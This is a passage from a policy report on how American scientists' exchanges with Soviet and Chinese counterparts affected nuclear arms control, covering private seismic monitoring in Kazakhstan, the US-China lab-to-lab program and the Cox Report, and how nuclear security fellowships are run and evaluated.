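By now Soviet scientists were doing their own analysis. Garwin explained to them the weak points of the American proposals, such as the difficulty of telling a warhead from a light decoy in space. Velikhov then led a critical review of similar laser weapons that Soviet designers were proposing. In 1984 Sagdeev and Andrei Kokoshin, a military analyst who later visited Washington before the Nunn-Lugar vote, led a study of how Moscow should respond. It recommended cheap countermeasures instead of a Soviet copy of Reagan's program. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in March 1985 with Velikhov among his advisers, called missile defense "sheer fantasy" that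 September. Over the next two years the Soviet Union closed most of the similar programs he had inherited.

An adviser with that kind of access can also spread a mistake quickly. In 1987 an institute director told Velikhov that detectors could find nuclear weapons on a ship from miles away by the trace of radioactive argon the weapons left in the air. Velikhov passed this on to Gorbachev before anyone had calculated whether the signal would stand out from the background, and Gorbachev announced it publicly. Sagdeev asked von Hippel to help deal with the resulting problem, and the two led a joint study of warhead detection. In July 1989 American and Soviet teams tested their instruments on a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea. The director's detector failed, but a Soviet helicopter with a neutron counter detected a warhead from about 70 metres away.

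### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in the summer of 1985 and offered to extend the pause if the United States joined. The Reagan administration refused, arguing among other things that nobody could verify the pause. Opponents of a test ban had also long argued that Moscow would never accept monitoring on Soviet territory. In 1963 they were largely right, since Soviet officials would allow little of it.

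Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), wanted to test that claim. He proposed private monitoring to a Soviet delegation led by Kokoshin at a conference in Virginia. Velikhov suggested something similar to von Hippel on a bus in Copenhagen in October 1985, possibly because Kokoshin had told him about Cochran. In May 1986 Velikhov held a workshop in Moscow for interested Western groups. The NRDC was the only remaining candidate, because the US Geological Survey, where one delegate worked, was unlikely to get permission from the White House, and an international group of legislators would proceed only if Washington joined the pause.

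The NRDC's chairman and Velikhov signed an agreement on 28 May. Each side would put three seismic stations around the other's main test site for a year, and the NRDC would organise and pay for the American team. The NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) says the project was meant to show that verification was "not an obstacle" to a test ban. Cochran's colleagues recruited seismologists from universities in California, Nevada and Colorado, who flew in with 20 tons of equipment. They set up the first station on 9 July, six weeks after the signing, according to *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*.

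The speed mattered in Moscow. Gorbachev had Velikhov brief the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, and many members disliked giving foreigners such access when the Americans had offered nothing in return. Afterwards Gorbachev wondered aloud whether to let the project continue. By his own account, Velikhov told him that the Americans were already there.

Not all the seismologists shared the NRDC's aims. Jonathan Berger, who led the California team, told the Los Angeles Times in *Seismology Experts* that he wanted no part in the politics and suspected that the Soviet government had motives beyond science. But he thought his team could still do valuable experiments.

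The stations showed that Moscow would let Americans bring in instruments and stay, which recordings made from abroad could not show. They did little to settle whether seismologists could detect small tests. In 1979 an array in Norway had already picked up a half-kiloton chemical explosion at the Kazakh site, 4,000 kilometres away, while the waves from a large earthquake were passing through. Von Hippel showed Gorbachev the recording in July 1986. The Soviet Union was not testing when it let the Americans in, so its leaders risked little by allowing foreigners to monitor the site.

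Representative Edward Markey displayed one of the seismographs in the House. Cochran and a congressional staffer explained the project to moderate Democrats who had not yet supported a halt to testing, and Cochran says this changed their position. The House then called for a joint one-year halt, provided that Moscow accepted inspections. The administration opposed the proposal and was slow to let Soviet seismologists into the United States for their half of the project. By the time they ran a demonstration near the Nevada test site in 1988, the United States was more reluctant than the Soviet Union to allow monitoring.

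Von Hippel traces the 1992 law that ended American testing, and the 1996 test ban treaty, back to the seismometers. His case that the stations influenced the House vote is convincing because members saw the evidence only weeks before. The later steps are weaker, because by 1992 the Soviet Union no longer existed and Congress had much better reasons to stop testing than the evidence from the three stations in Kazakhstan.

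### Who was using whom

Evangelista has made the fullest case that these contacts changed Soviet policy. In *Unarmed Forces*, he disputes the claims that the scientists had negligible influence and that Reagan alone deserves credit for ending the Cold War. He later wrote for ISSF, an online forum on security studies, that he had worked in the Moscow archives of the Academy of Sciences, the Foreign Ministry and the Party's Central Committee. In his account, a few scientists with personal access to the leaders could change policy in a system that ignored public opinion, and their foreign colleagues gave them ideas and standing.

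The first reason to doubt this is that the Soviet government chose its delegates. In the early years it saw Pugwash as a way to spread its own proposals, and it used its control over travel to keep delegates in line. *Party, Peers, Publicity*, a study of the first Soviet delegates by the historian Fabian Lüscher, describes the overlapping loyalties that resulted. A delegate would lose his place if he contradicted the government too loudly, and his Western colleagues' trust if he never departed from its position. Surveillance continued long afterwards. Garwin recalled that when the Soviet hosts left the room, Velikhov assured the Americans that no word would be missed, which they took to mean that they were being recorded.

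This kind of control shut out the most independent people. The physicist Andrei Sakharov wrote to the Pugwash conferences in 1975 and 1982, when the authorities were persecuting him. The second letter never reached its intended meeting. *Two Letters to the Pugwash*, a paper given in July 2026, treats the letters as a critique of both Soviet science diplomacy and the limits of Pugwash.

Western critics were therefore right that Moscow wanted to use the visitors, but in the 1980s the people using them were reformers. Von Hippel knew that Velikhov and Kokoshin wanted foreign support for proposals they were already making. He also suspected that they benefited from his organization's name, which seemed to make him the spokesman for all American scientists. This supports Evangelista's argument by showing that the contacts mattered in Soviet politics, but it weakens the claim that Americans supplied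 the ideas. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, describes a view that the changes that ended the Cold War came from the Soviet system's own evolution, and that American policy influenced them but did not cause them.

Access also depended heavily on who led the Soviet Union. The same arguments that took years to make headway under Brezhnev took months under Gorbachev, who already wanted to end the arms race. Even then, access was fragile. In 1989 Gorbachev asked Velikhov to chair the new parliament's committee on the armed forces, but the defense industry wanted its own candidate, and Velikhov did not get the post.

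In a review of the historical literature on Pugwash, Rubinson reports that people closely involved in negotiating the 1963 and 1972 treaties directly credited the conferences. Gorbachev also told Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who helped found them, that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in shaping his views on nuclear weapons. Karnofsky, whose foundation, Open Philanthropy, paid for the review, found this a fairly strong case for influence, though he noted that he had not seen a detailed one.

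The case for Pugwash's influence rests mostly on testimony. Former negotiators and a former leader had little to lose by being generous to Pugwash, and none of them could say what they would have decided without it. Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, lists obstacles to better evidence, including the privacy of the meetings and the organisation's complicated structure. Privacy made the conferences useful by letting Soviet delegates speak more freely, but it also makes their results hard to prove. Christiansen and Simonen (2025), in *Pugwash in the 21st Century*, speak of a "modest impact on world politics".

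The evidence is better on the narrower question of whether the exchanges built expertise. In 1964, the head of the Soviet delegation doubted the case against missile defense when Americans presented it. Twenty years later, Soviet scientists used their own calculations to make that case to their government, in opposition to Soviet weapons designers.

### Russian experts after 1991

When the Soviet Union ended, these scientists lost the state that had paid them and given them access. Some American foundations then tried to support Russian experts who would be independent of the government, which had hardly been possible before.

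Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Opening the Closed Cities of the Soviet Union* (2010) describes the work of the Russian-American Nuclear Security Advisory Council. Kenneth Luongo, a former Energy Department official, founded the council in 1997 and worked closely with von Hippel's group at Princeton. The council promoted a government program to create civilian jobs in the closed cities where Russia designed and built its nuclear weapons. Pay there had fallen to as little as $100 a month and often arrived late. Carnegie gave the council about $768,000 from 1999 to 2006.

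The jobs program failed. American auditors found in 2001 that it had spent most of its money in the United States, and it effectively ended in 2003 after the two governments could not agree on liability for accidents. But with Carnegie's support, the council also helped set up two nonproliferation centers staffed by former weapons scientists. One was in Sarov, the Russian counterpart of Los Alamos. The center's director, Yuri Yudin, whom the state had assigned to work in the city straight from university, said that without the council's help finding foundations, the center might never have opened, let alone survived nine or ten years as an independent organisation in a closed city.

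The centers were still working in 2010, but conditions had been getting worse for a decade. Under Vladimir Putin, the security services restricted visits to the closed cities from about 2000. On one trip they turned away Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, after American embassy officials joined his party. Higher oil prices meant Russia no longer needed American money. The MacArthur Foundation closed its Moscow office in 2015, after Russian legislators put it on a list of foreign organisations they wanted to ban. In April 2022, weeks after invading Ukraine, the Russian government shut the Carnegie Moscow Center, which the Carnegie Endowment had opened in the 1990s.

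After New START ended, CISAC's *Scientists can save nuclear arms control* (2026) asked whether scientists could step in as they had in the past. Cochran had already been pessimistic about Russia. Asked after Velikhov's death in late 2024 whether there was anyone in Moscow he would like to work with, he said he did not think so and that Americans might have to wait until Putin was gone.

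## Scientist exchanges with China

In May 1988, Wolfgang Panofsky met about thirty Chinese scientists in Beijing and asked whether they would hold talks like those American scientists were holding with the Soviets. Panofsky chaired the National Academy of Sciences committee that ran the Soviet talks, and he had helped start Stanford's arms control course in 1970. Many of the Chinese scientists had built their country's nuclear weapons, but very few people in China studied arms control, and the country had not joined the nonproliferation treaty.

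### Bomb designers take up arms control

Hsu (1999), in *The Impact of Government Restructuring on Chinese Nuclear Arms Control*, dates the first Chinese studies of arms control to the mid-1980s. President Reagan's plan for a missile shield worried Chinese leaders, because a shield might cancel out their small nuclear force and an arms race would take money from economic development. Several organisations began to study the problem, and the weapons program had the most technical knowledge. The China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs the country's warheads, has its main site near Mianyang in Sichuan but did much of its arms control research at its theoretical institute in Beijing.

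The weapons scientists also had a practical reason to learn about arms control. Their leader, Zhu Guangya, a physicist with a doctorate from Michigan, had told the government in 1963 that the Limited Test Ban Treaty was a scam to keep China from getting the bomb. In 1986 Deng Xiaoping gave up atmospheric testing under foreign pressure, overruling the people who ran the weapons program. *Controlled Exchanges* (Wang, 2019) uses Panofsky's diaries and Chinese memoirs to show that Zhu and his colleagues then realised diplomacy could suddenly change their work, and that they expected Washington to propose a complete test ban next.

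Panofsky got his meeting because he had spent years advising China on a particle collider. Zhu did not attend, so T. D. Lee, a Chinese-American Nobel laureate who knew both men, arranged a lunch for the next day. Zhu promised to do his best. In October six Chinese specialists met the American committee for two days. The talks lapsed after the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 1989 and resumed in California in 1991. That year Zhu became chairman of a new Chinese Scientists' Group on Arms Control, which became the committee's regular partner.

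All the group's members worked for the government. At the first meeting a Chinese participant had asked Panofsky whether scientists who took state money for such talks could still speak independently, and Panofsky answered that the talks would be useful anyway. Hu Side, who later headed the weapons academy, recalled that Zhu needed permission for the October meeting from the Central Military Commission, which controls the armed forces. The delegates reported to Zhu every night, and he suggested questions to ask and opinions to express.

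Zhu used the dialogue to build an arms control profession. In September 1990 he called a meeting to add staff for arms control studies, and he began training students in arms control physics as a new branch of applied physics.

### Seminars and fellowships

Other meetings brought more people into the exchanges. Hu Side and ISODARCO, an international group that runs courses and conferences on arms control, held a conference in China every two years. John Lewis, who had co-founded the Stanford center and written a history of the Chinese bomb, organised yearly conferences with a Beijing think tank. Both officials and scholars attended. In 2008, the National Academy's committee and its Chinese partner published a glossary of nuclear security terms in English and Chinese to help each side understand what the other meant.

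Some Chinese specialists spent longer periods at American centers. Zou Yunhua, Zhu's assistant, worked with Panofsky at Stanford's accelerator laboratory. Sun Xiangli, a student at the Beijing institute, went to Lewis's group at Stanford and later headed an arms control research division in the weapons academy. Li Bin, who directed the Beijing institute's arms control division, held a MacArthur fellowship at MIT and Princeton, according to a biographical note in a paper by Dunn and Li. He later became a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, where he ran an arms control program that students could join without entering the weapons laboratories.

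The American committee relied on foundation money, but Zhu declined to seek foreign grants for Chinese arms control research. His specialists therefore did not depend on foreign donors, unlike Russia's independent centers after 1991. They also had less freedom to disagree with their government. At the first meeting, Panofsky criticised American nuclear doctrine, but no Chinese speaker directly questioned any part of China's.

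### The weapons laboratories meet

Contacts between the two countries' weapons laboratories began a decade before Panofsky's meeting. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, describes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) how they grew out of ordinary physics. Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai, had worked in Copenhagen in the 1960s with a scientist who later joined Los Alamos. Yang came to Los Alamos with a Chinese delegation in 1978 and then spent sixteen years arranging visits. He had closer ties to the Chinese weapons program than the Americans realised.

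Both sides used the visits to learn about each other. Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, toured the Lop Nur test site in 1982 and brought home rock samples, because American scientists wanted to know how the ground there carried seismic waves. Five Americans, three of them with links to intelligence analysis, visited Lop Nur and other weapons sites in 1990. According to the American Foreign Service Association, what American visitors learned about the geology and depth of the test tunnels later helped Washington estimate the size of Chinese explosions. Washington had lacked such information about the Soviet site, which caused years of dispute over the 150-kiloton limit.

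In February 1994 Hu Side and a general who oversaw weapons research toured the American weapons laboratories. Hecker had been helping Russian laboratories guard their nuclear materials, and he went to Mianyang that October partly to find out whether China needed similar help. His hosts mainly wanted to collaborate on physics. They also told him that China needed a few more tests before it signed a test ban. China conducted one of those tests at Lop Nur during his visit, but he learned this only years later.

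The State Department had approved an exchange program that July, but it limited the subjects to arms control and nonproliferation, and officials from six agencies supervised the work. Hecker thinks these restrictions caused the laboratories to lose their ties with the Chinese weapons physicists, who had little interest in those subjects. The program was also small. At its peak it paid for the equivalent of two full-time scientists at each of three American laboratories, and no money went to China.

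Prindle (1998), a manager at the Sandia laboratory, gives an insider's account of the projects in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*. In August 1997 eighteen scientists travelled 28 hours from Mianyang to Beijing for a workshop on export controls. American speakers explained how their laboratories help officials decide which nuclear technologies need a license. A representative of the weapons academy concluded that it should do the same in China, saying that "the government has to listen to us."

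The largest project was a model storage room for nuclear material at a civilian institute near Beijing, which the two sides showed to Chinese officials in summer 1998. The Chinese supplied the room, the material and the measuring instruments, and the Americans supplied sensors and software. A proposed joint seismic study of mine blasts did not go ahead. The weapons academy said such work was outside its scope, and the institute that had run China's nuclear tests feared revealing the yields of past explosions.

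### The Cox Report

In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican, to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China's missile program. That October the committee extended its inquiry to the weapons laboratories. In 1995 a Chinese informant had brought the CIA documents showing that Beijing had information on seven American warheads. In the public version of its report, released in May 1999, the committee alleged that China had stolen design information on every warhead then deployed on American ballistic missiles. It also alleged that the laboratory exchanges made it easier for China to target American weapons scientists.

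A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah found that China had obtained classified weapons information by spying, and that this had probably sped up its weapons work. The panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It also asked the government to assess the scientific contacts separately and noted their possible value for nuclear safety.

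The case against the exchange program itself was weak. The informant appeared in 1995, before the program's first workshop, so his documents cannot have come from it, though they might have come from earlier visits. Stanford's arms control center published a critique titled *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999). In it, Marco Di Capua, a Livermore physicist, wrote that Chinese visitors to his laboratory could enter no classified area except the director's office, and that counterintelligence officers checked the visitors' backgrounds and questioned American travellers when they came home. But the critics were not neutral. Panofsky had started the dialogue, the critique's editor had gone to Beijing with him in October 1988, and Richard Garwin, another member of that delegation, sat on the Jeremiah panel.

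The criticism came too late to save the program. Los Alamos had already fired Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born scientist whom the FBI suspected of spying. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage. Lee waited for trial in solitary confinement, pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling secret information and received an apology from the judge. The Congressional Research Service's *China* recounts that Congress responded to the affair by creating the National Nuclear Security Administration, which now funds the university consortia on test monitoring. American agencies discouraged contacts with China, and the Chinese government broke them off.

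Hu Side told Hecker in 2004 that the Chinese side wanted to resume the exchanges. But the general in charge of Chinese weapons research insisted that Washington first state in writing that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. The American official who tried to arrange this could get the administration to agree to "legal" but not "beneficial". The Chinese demand was partly personal, because many people in China had believed the Cox Report, and the scientists who had built the country's weapons found that even their relatives and friends thought they had relied on stolen designs.

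Chinese civilian institutes kept working with the American laboratories, and the two governments opened a nuclear security training center near Beijing in 2016. The Chinese weapons academy was still holding exchanges with Russian weapons laboratories in 2020.

### What the exchanges changed

China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1992 and signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in September 1996. Garwin has counted the test-ban signature among the achievements of the National Academy of Sciences' dialogue. Panofsky thought the talks had probably helped persuade China to stop insisting on a right to use nuclear explosions for civil engineering. He Zuoxiu, a physicist who had defended that right to Panofsky, changed his mind, but said he had done so on his own, because of the pollution.

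Alastair Iain Johnston, a Harvard political scientist, argues that taking part in international talks obliged China to find people who could follow them, and that these specialists and their offices then had a stake in further agreements. His argument does not depend on which side persuaded the other. In his chapter of the Stanford critique, he explained that this could matter even in a one-party state because Chinese policy usually comes out of bargaining between rival organisations, and officials can all belong to the Communist Party without wanting the same things.

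Prindle describes how three Chinese nuclear institutes competed in 1997 for the technical work that arms control would bring. One got test-ban verification, another got the control of nuclear materials, and the third, the weapons academy, got warhead reductions. Each then had a stake in the agreements' success.

But this contest and the foreign ministry's new arms control department both came a year after China signed the test ban, so neither can explain the signature. Johnston himself attributes much of the decision to sign to China's concern for its reputation abroad. The specialists from the weapons program are more likely to have influenced it, because Zhu had been adding to their number since 1990 and some of them took part in the test-ban negotiations.

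The same specialists also helped China finish testing before the ban. In 1986 and again in 1992, Zhu and his colleagues persuaded the government to speed up its tests because they expected a treaty. The last explosion was on 29 July 1996, and Beijing announced a halt within hours. These tests gave China smaller and lighter warheads, and Zhu could accept a ban more easily because he had prepared for it. Signing still left China at a disadvantage, since it had tested about 45 times and the United States 1,054 times. Hecker thinks the shortage of test data still limits what China's designers can do.

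Hecker also believes that the Chinese visitors wanted to learn how American laboratories worked more than they wanted particular secrets, which, if true, should trouble defenders of the exchanges. The weapons academy later rebuilt itself on the American model and opened its own graduate school, which had 1,266 students in 2021. Security officers could not have kept this kind of knowledge from visitors, though Chinese scientists who had trained at American universities probably brought home much more of it.

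The arms control community stayed small by comparison. Hu told Hecker in 2004 that only about 100 of the academy's 20,000 employees worked on the security of nuclear materials and related subjects. Hsu described the community as scattered across organisations that seldom cooperated. In the 1990s its military members worked under a weapons research agency that Hsu said was probably a "stepchild" in the military's inner circle, so they were some distance from the generals who decide how many missiles China needs.

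China has since expanded its arsenal from a few hundred warheads to about 600, and the American government expects more than 1,000 by 2030. Beijing has refused to join arms control talks with Washington and Moscow, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller than theirs. A Chinese commentary published by the Arms Control Association (2026) blames Washington, claiming that it has never taken China's concerns seriously. The exchanges may have slowed or delayed the expansion, but there is no evidence that they did.

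The Soviet exchanges had more effect in the 1980s because scientists who opposed the weapons designers could take their case to Gorbachev. In China the arms controllers worked for the weapons program, and Zhu led both. He could bring ideas to China's leaders, but he had little reason to bring one that would hurt the program. Deng had made his main concession, the end of atmospheric testing, two years before the dialogue began. Neither Wang nor Hecker describes a later Chinese leader who used the scientists' arguments against the military, as Gorbachev did.

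American leaders did not always listen either. Hecker visited North Korea seven times between 2004 and 2010 and compared notes with Hu Side after each trip. He briefed every administration from George W. Bush's to Joe Biden's on what he had learned, but he concedes that the briefings had little effect on policy.

### The dialogues in 2025 and 2026

In 2004 the American government began sponsoring a semi-official dialogue with China on nuclear strategy. It brought together think-tank experts, retired officials and military leaders, and serving officials from both countries (Pacific Forum, 2024). The Trump administration withdrew funding for the dialogue in 2019. In 2020 Brad Roberts of the Livermore laboratory reviewed several such dialogues and found that they had helped each side understand the other's doctrine and terminology but had produced no lasting change in policy. Official talks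 restarted in November 2023 but soon stalled. Unofficial talks that dealt with nuclear weapons in detail resumed only in March 2024, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

Private organisations now run most of these exchanges. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington nonprofit, held a second meeting with Chinese experts in 2025 on safeguards against the accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. NTI (2026) reported that the two sides would draw up a detailed work plan and a third meeting should follow in Beijing around October 2026. NTI and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies have also started a two-year project on nuclear risks, with a workshop in Shanghai in June.

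In July 2026 experts met at the training center near Beijing, ten years after the two governments opened it together. Thorpe (2026), in an article for NTI, noted that official channels were down but the experts could still agree on a good deal. Since 2013, Chinese specialists have found it hard to get permission to travel, so most such meetings take place in China.

The weapons laboratories are unlikely to return to these exchanges soon. In a recent report called "Containment Breach", committees in the House of Representatives accused the Energy Department of letting research partnerships contribute to China's military rise. Hecker thinks the report sounds alarmingly like the Cox Report.

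## Fellowships for nuclear security specialists

Talks like those with Soviet and Chinese scientists need a supply of new experts. Since the 1980s, many newcomers have entered the field through fellowships, which pay an individual to study or work on a subject for a fixed period. Depending on the program, fellows may leave with a finished book, a grounding in a second discipline, a first job or a network of colleagues.

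### A year to write

Frank Stanton, the president of the television network CBS, joined a committee in 1954 that planned how the United States would survive a nuclear attack. He worked on how the country would communicate afterwards, and he chaired RAND in the 1960s. His foundation set up the Stanton Nuclear Security Fellows in 2009, and the first fellows began work in 2010. The Stanton Foundation's *International and Nuclear Security* lists seven hosts: Harvard, Stanford, MIT, Texas A&M University, RAND, the Carnegie Endowment and the Council on Foreign Relations.

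Fellows spend most of the year on research they proposed themselves, among people who work on similar problems, much as the first fellows at Ford's university centers did. RAND pays $75,000 to doctoral students, $110,000 to postdoctoral researchers and $137,000 to junior professors, and its fellows may spend up to one day a week on studies for RAND's clients. Under its *Stanton Nuclear Security Fellowship*, the Council on Foreign Relations asks fellows for at least one document useful to policymakers and provides mentors from its staff. MIT pays fellows for ten months and accepts book manuscripts, articles or dissertation chapters. A junior professor who needs a book to get tenure can therefore write much of it on a Stanton fellowship without teaching.

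The Stanton fellowship is hard to enter from outside the field. According to the MIT Security Studies Program's *Stanton Nuclear Security Fellows Program*, doctoral students must be writing a dissertation on nuclear security and have finished three chapters. RAND has a similar rule. Applicants who meet these requirements have usually spent several years on the subject.

Most of the fellows are also social scientists or historians. RAND's roster lists 32 fellows from 2010 to 2026, and only six had doctorates in physics or engineering. Ford's centers tried to put physicists and political scientists in the same building, but a program that awards fellowships for individual proposals has no particular reason to balance the two fields.

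The number of Stanton fellows fell from 18 in 2010–11 to 14 in 2020–21 and 12 a year later. RAND has gone two years without any. The *Historical Roster of CFR's Stanton Nuclear Security Fellowship* also shows two years without a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations. Stanford had three Stanton fellows in the first year, but when CISAC announced its fellows for 2026–27, it thanked the MacArthur Foundation for its nuclear security fellowship and did not mention Stanton.

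### Learning a second discipline

When the MacArthur Foundation entered the field in the 1980s, it wanted to bring in non-specialists. Jerome Wiesner, who had helped plan the program as a MacArthur board member, told Physics Today that one aim was to attract people from a wider range of disciplines. The largest grant in the first round, $6.24 million, went to the Social Science Research Council in New York for fellowships. The grant paid for 32 doctoral and postdoctoral fellowships and two mid-career ones each year for five years, according to Physics Today's *MacArthur doubles the money for research on arms control*. That comes to about $37,000 per fellowship, or roughly $110,000 in today's money, the same as a RAND postdoctoral stipend.

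The fellowships covered training as well as research, so scholars could use them to learn subjects their own departments did not teach. Science for Peace's *Letters* reports that Barry O'Neill, who taught industrial engineering at Northwestern University, used a MacArthur fellowship to write a book applying game theory to the escalation of international conflicts. Another member of the group went to the Harvard center to study how new technology might affect biological warfare. In 1995 a newsletter for scholars of Africa carried the council's call for applicants. Applicants could be of any nationality, and postdoctoral researchers were eligible for ten years after their doctorates.

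This design can bring new people into the field, which Stanton's fellowships are unlikely to do because of their entry rules. But a fellowship cannot give a scholar a job in the new subject when it ends. Frank von Hippel complained in 2003 that universities were creating no faculty posts for scientists in arms control, after the council had awarded these fellowships for 15 years. The council's committee on peace and security had closed in 2000.

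### Jobs in Washington

The Scoville Peace Fellowship pays people who have just left college or graduate school to work for six to nine months at one of more than two dozen think tanks and advocacy groups in Washington. Carnegie Corporation of New York supported it from its start in 1987. The program has awarded 226 fellowships, about six a year (Scoville Peace Fellowship, 2025).

Scoville fellows earn about $50,000 a year, according to PCDN's job notice *Scoville Peace and Security Fellowship*. One RAND postdoctoral stipend would pay for three or four of them. For many, the alternative would be an unpaid internship. Cath Thompson, a 2011 fellow from the Midwest, writes on the program's website that she knew nobody in Washington and could not have afforded an unpaid internship. Fellows also get mentors, meetings with officials and some money for training. One used his training money to revive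 his Chinese, which he believes helped him get a job at the Defense Department.

The website also has a rare statement of what a fellow would have done without the fellowship. Philipp Bleek, a fellow in 1999 who went on to work on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as an academic and in government, is "pretty sure" he would otherwise be working on something like environmental policy or trade. His guess is better evidence of the fellowship's effect than a job title, because he is comparing two careers. But the program chose which alumni to quote, and not every fellow seems to have stayed in the field. One who answered a request for news from Carnegie Corporation of New York (2015) was a consultant at the Inter-American Development Bank.

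The Stanton Foundation also paid for the Council on Foreign Relations' *International Affairs Fellowship in Nuclear Security*, which ran from 2011 to 2018 and placed university scholars in American agencies and international organisations for a year. Neil Narang, an assistant professor at the University of California, Santa Barbara, advised the Office of the Secretary of Defense in 2015–16 and said that the year had enriched his research and teaching. The Council also hoped that officials would learn from the scholars' research, but that is harder to achieve in 12 months because a newcomer must first learn how the office works. The clearest gain was probably for Narang's students, whose teacher had seen how the Pentagon makes decisions.

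### Learning from former negotiators

The Project on Nuclear Issues helps young specialists meet one another more than it gives them money or time. It began in 2003 and is run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an independent Washington think tank. According to CSIS's *About the Project on Nuclear Issues*, it holds conferences where they present research, takes them to nuclear sites and runs day-long workshops with senior officials. A separate group for people with five to fifteen years' experience also mentors the younger ones. Members keep their jobs, so a weapons engineer, an Air Force officer and a doctoral student can all take part. Supporting them this way costs much less than paying each a year's salary, but it doesn't give them enough time to write a book.

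Future Arms Control Experts, a newer program that the National Nuclear Security Administration runs with CSIS, tries to pass on what negotiators and inspectors know before they die or lose touch with the field. It began taking applications in 2024. CSIS's *Future Arms Control Experts* describes a year of online teaching, a seminar of several days, and simulations. Participants need at least five years' experience. They also help build an online archive of documents and recorded interviews, so later specialists can use some of the material without joining the program.

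The first class had 20 members, split into five teams that each studied one treaty with people who had worked on it. *Negotiating Stability* (Cortino, 2025) describes how one team studied the 2002 Moscow Treaty, which limited the United States and Russia to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed warheads each. Scholars had written little about the treaty, so the team interviewed people connected with the negotiations. They learned that it was something of a consolation prize for Russia after the United States left the ABM Treaty, and that talks on verification had stalled, so the treaty had no way of checking compliance. Each team then briefed the class alongside a leading figure from its treaty's negotiations.

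This is a good way to recover knowledge that nobody wrote down. But negotiators also learn by negotiating, and the United States and Russia have not replaced New START. The program's graduates may wait years to use what they learned, as Soviet specialists at the Harvard center did in the early 1980s.

### What evaluators have measured

None of these programs seems to have published an evaluation that compares its fellows with non-fellows. The closest is the National Research Council's 2008 assessment of the 253 senior fellowships that the United States Institute of Peace had awarded since 1987. These were similar in form to Stanton's, with ten months in Washington to pursue a project, but they went to established scholars and practitioners and covered all kinds of conflict.

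The council's committee wrote to the 184 former fellows it could reach, and 116 replied. Two-thirds rated the program excellent, the highest of five ratings. Nearly all said it had increased their knowledge of their subject, and more than 40 percent had informally advised American agencies during the fellowship. Among fellows from 1987 to 2001, 22 percent had taken part in a congressional briefing and 11 percent had testified before Congress. Among those from 2002 to 2007, 17 percent had taken part in a briefing and 7 percent had testified.

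Fewer than half of the 246 former fellows replied, and *Views of Former Fellows*, the National Academies chapter with these results, warns that those who had lost touch with the institute might think less well of it. The complaints are perhaps more useful than the ratings. Some said that the institute's staff had asked them to help with its programs at the expense of their own research, and that other fellows were hardly ever in their offices. RAND limits client studies to one day a week, which avoids the first problem and gives fellows a reason to come in.

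The committee knew that its survey could not show whether the program had helped anyone's career. It wrote that the best method would be to choose fellows at random from all the applicants good enough to accept, then later compare them with those not chosen. The institute had not selected fellows that way, and it kept the names of unsuccessful applicants confidential, so the committee could not contact them.

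### The first Stanton fellows

The Stanton Foundation's *Stanton Nuclear Security Fellows Seminar* (2011) has short biographies of the first 18 fellows, three at each of six host institutions. At least 14 of them had worked, published or begun a dissertation on nuclear weapons, nuclear energy or missiles before their fellowships. James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, had already written two studies of deterrence with small arsenals. Gaurav Kampani had spent seven years working on South Asian weapons programs at a nonproliferation center in California. Wu Riqiang had designed missiles in China for six years before moving to the arms control program at Tsinghua University.

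The other four cases are less clear. Emma Belcher had advised the Australian prime minister on security and held a Harvard fellowship, but her biography does not mention nuclear work. Petr Topychkanov had served in the Russian army and worked for the Moscow Patriarchate of the Orthodox Church before he joined Carnegie's Moscow office.

Some Stanton fellows have stayed in the field. Robert Reardon, one of RAND's first three fellows, later received National Nuclear Security Administration funding for nuclear policy research. Brandon Cortino was his research assistant before joining the first class of Future Arms Control Experts, according to CRDF Global, a nonprofit that works on international security. According to CSIS's *Class of 2022-2025*, Edward Geist, a fellow at RAND in 2013–14, was on its permanent research staff when he joined a CSIS program for mid-career specialists. Heather Williams,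 who held her fellowship at MIT in 2020–21, now directs the Project on Nuclear Issues.

The number of the 18 fellows who still work on nuclear policy is a limited measure of the program's effect. Fourteen already worked in the field, so the fellowship could have recruited at most the four whose earlier work is unclear. It may have kept some of the 14 from leaving or improved their work, but a list of current jobs cannot show either.

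Suppose a program chooses 20 fellows from 100 applicants, and 16 of them still work on nuclear policy ten years later. The program can truthfully report that 80 percent stayed. But the selection committee preferred applicants who had already shown commitment, and 14 of the 20 would have stayed without the money, so the program added only two specialists. At $110,000 each, the fellowships cost $2.2 million, which is $137,500 for each fellow still in the field but $1.1 million for each one who would otherwise have left.

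Comparing the fellows with all the rejected applicants would overstate the fellowship's effect. If 40 of the 80 rejected applicants stayed in the field, the fellowship would seem to raise the chance of staying from 50 to 80 percent. The true effect in this example is ten percentage points, from 70 to 80. The other 20 points reflect the committee's skill at picking people who were already likely to stay.

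### Near misses

A fairer comparison is between applicants who narrowly won a fellowship and those who narrowly missed one. Selection committees can seldom rank such close applications with confidence, so the two groups should be similar in ability and commitment. If their careers then differ, the fellowship is the most likely reason.

A study of a program this small would have trouble detecting a modest effect, however. Distinguishing a rate of 80 percent from one of 70 percent would take about 290 people in each group, assuming the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm and 80 percent chance of finding a real effect. At 12 to 18 fellows a year, the Stanton program would need 16 to 24 years to reach that number, and only a few fellows each year would be borderline cases. Detecting a 30-point difference would take about 40 people in each group. With a near-miss study, the foundation could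 therefore learn whether the fellowship made a very large difference to people's careers, but probably not whether it made a small one.

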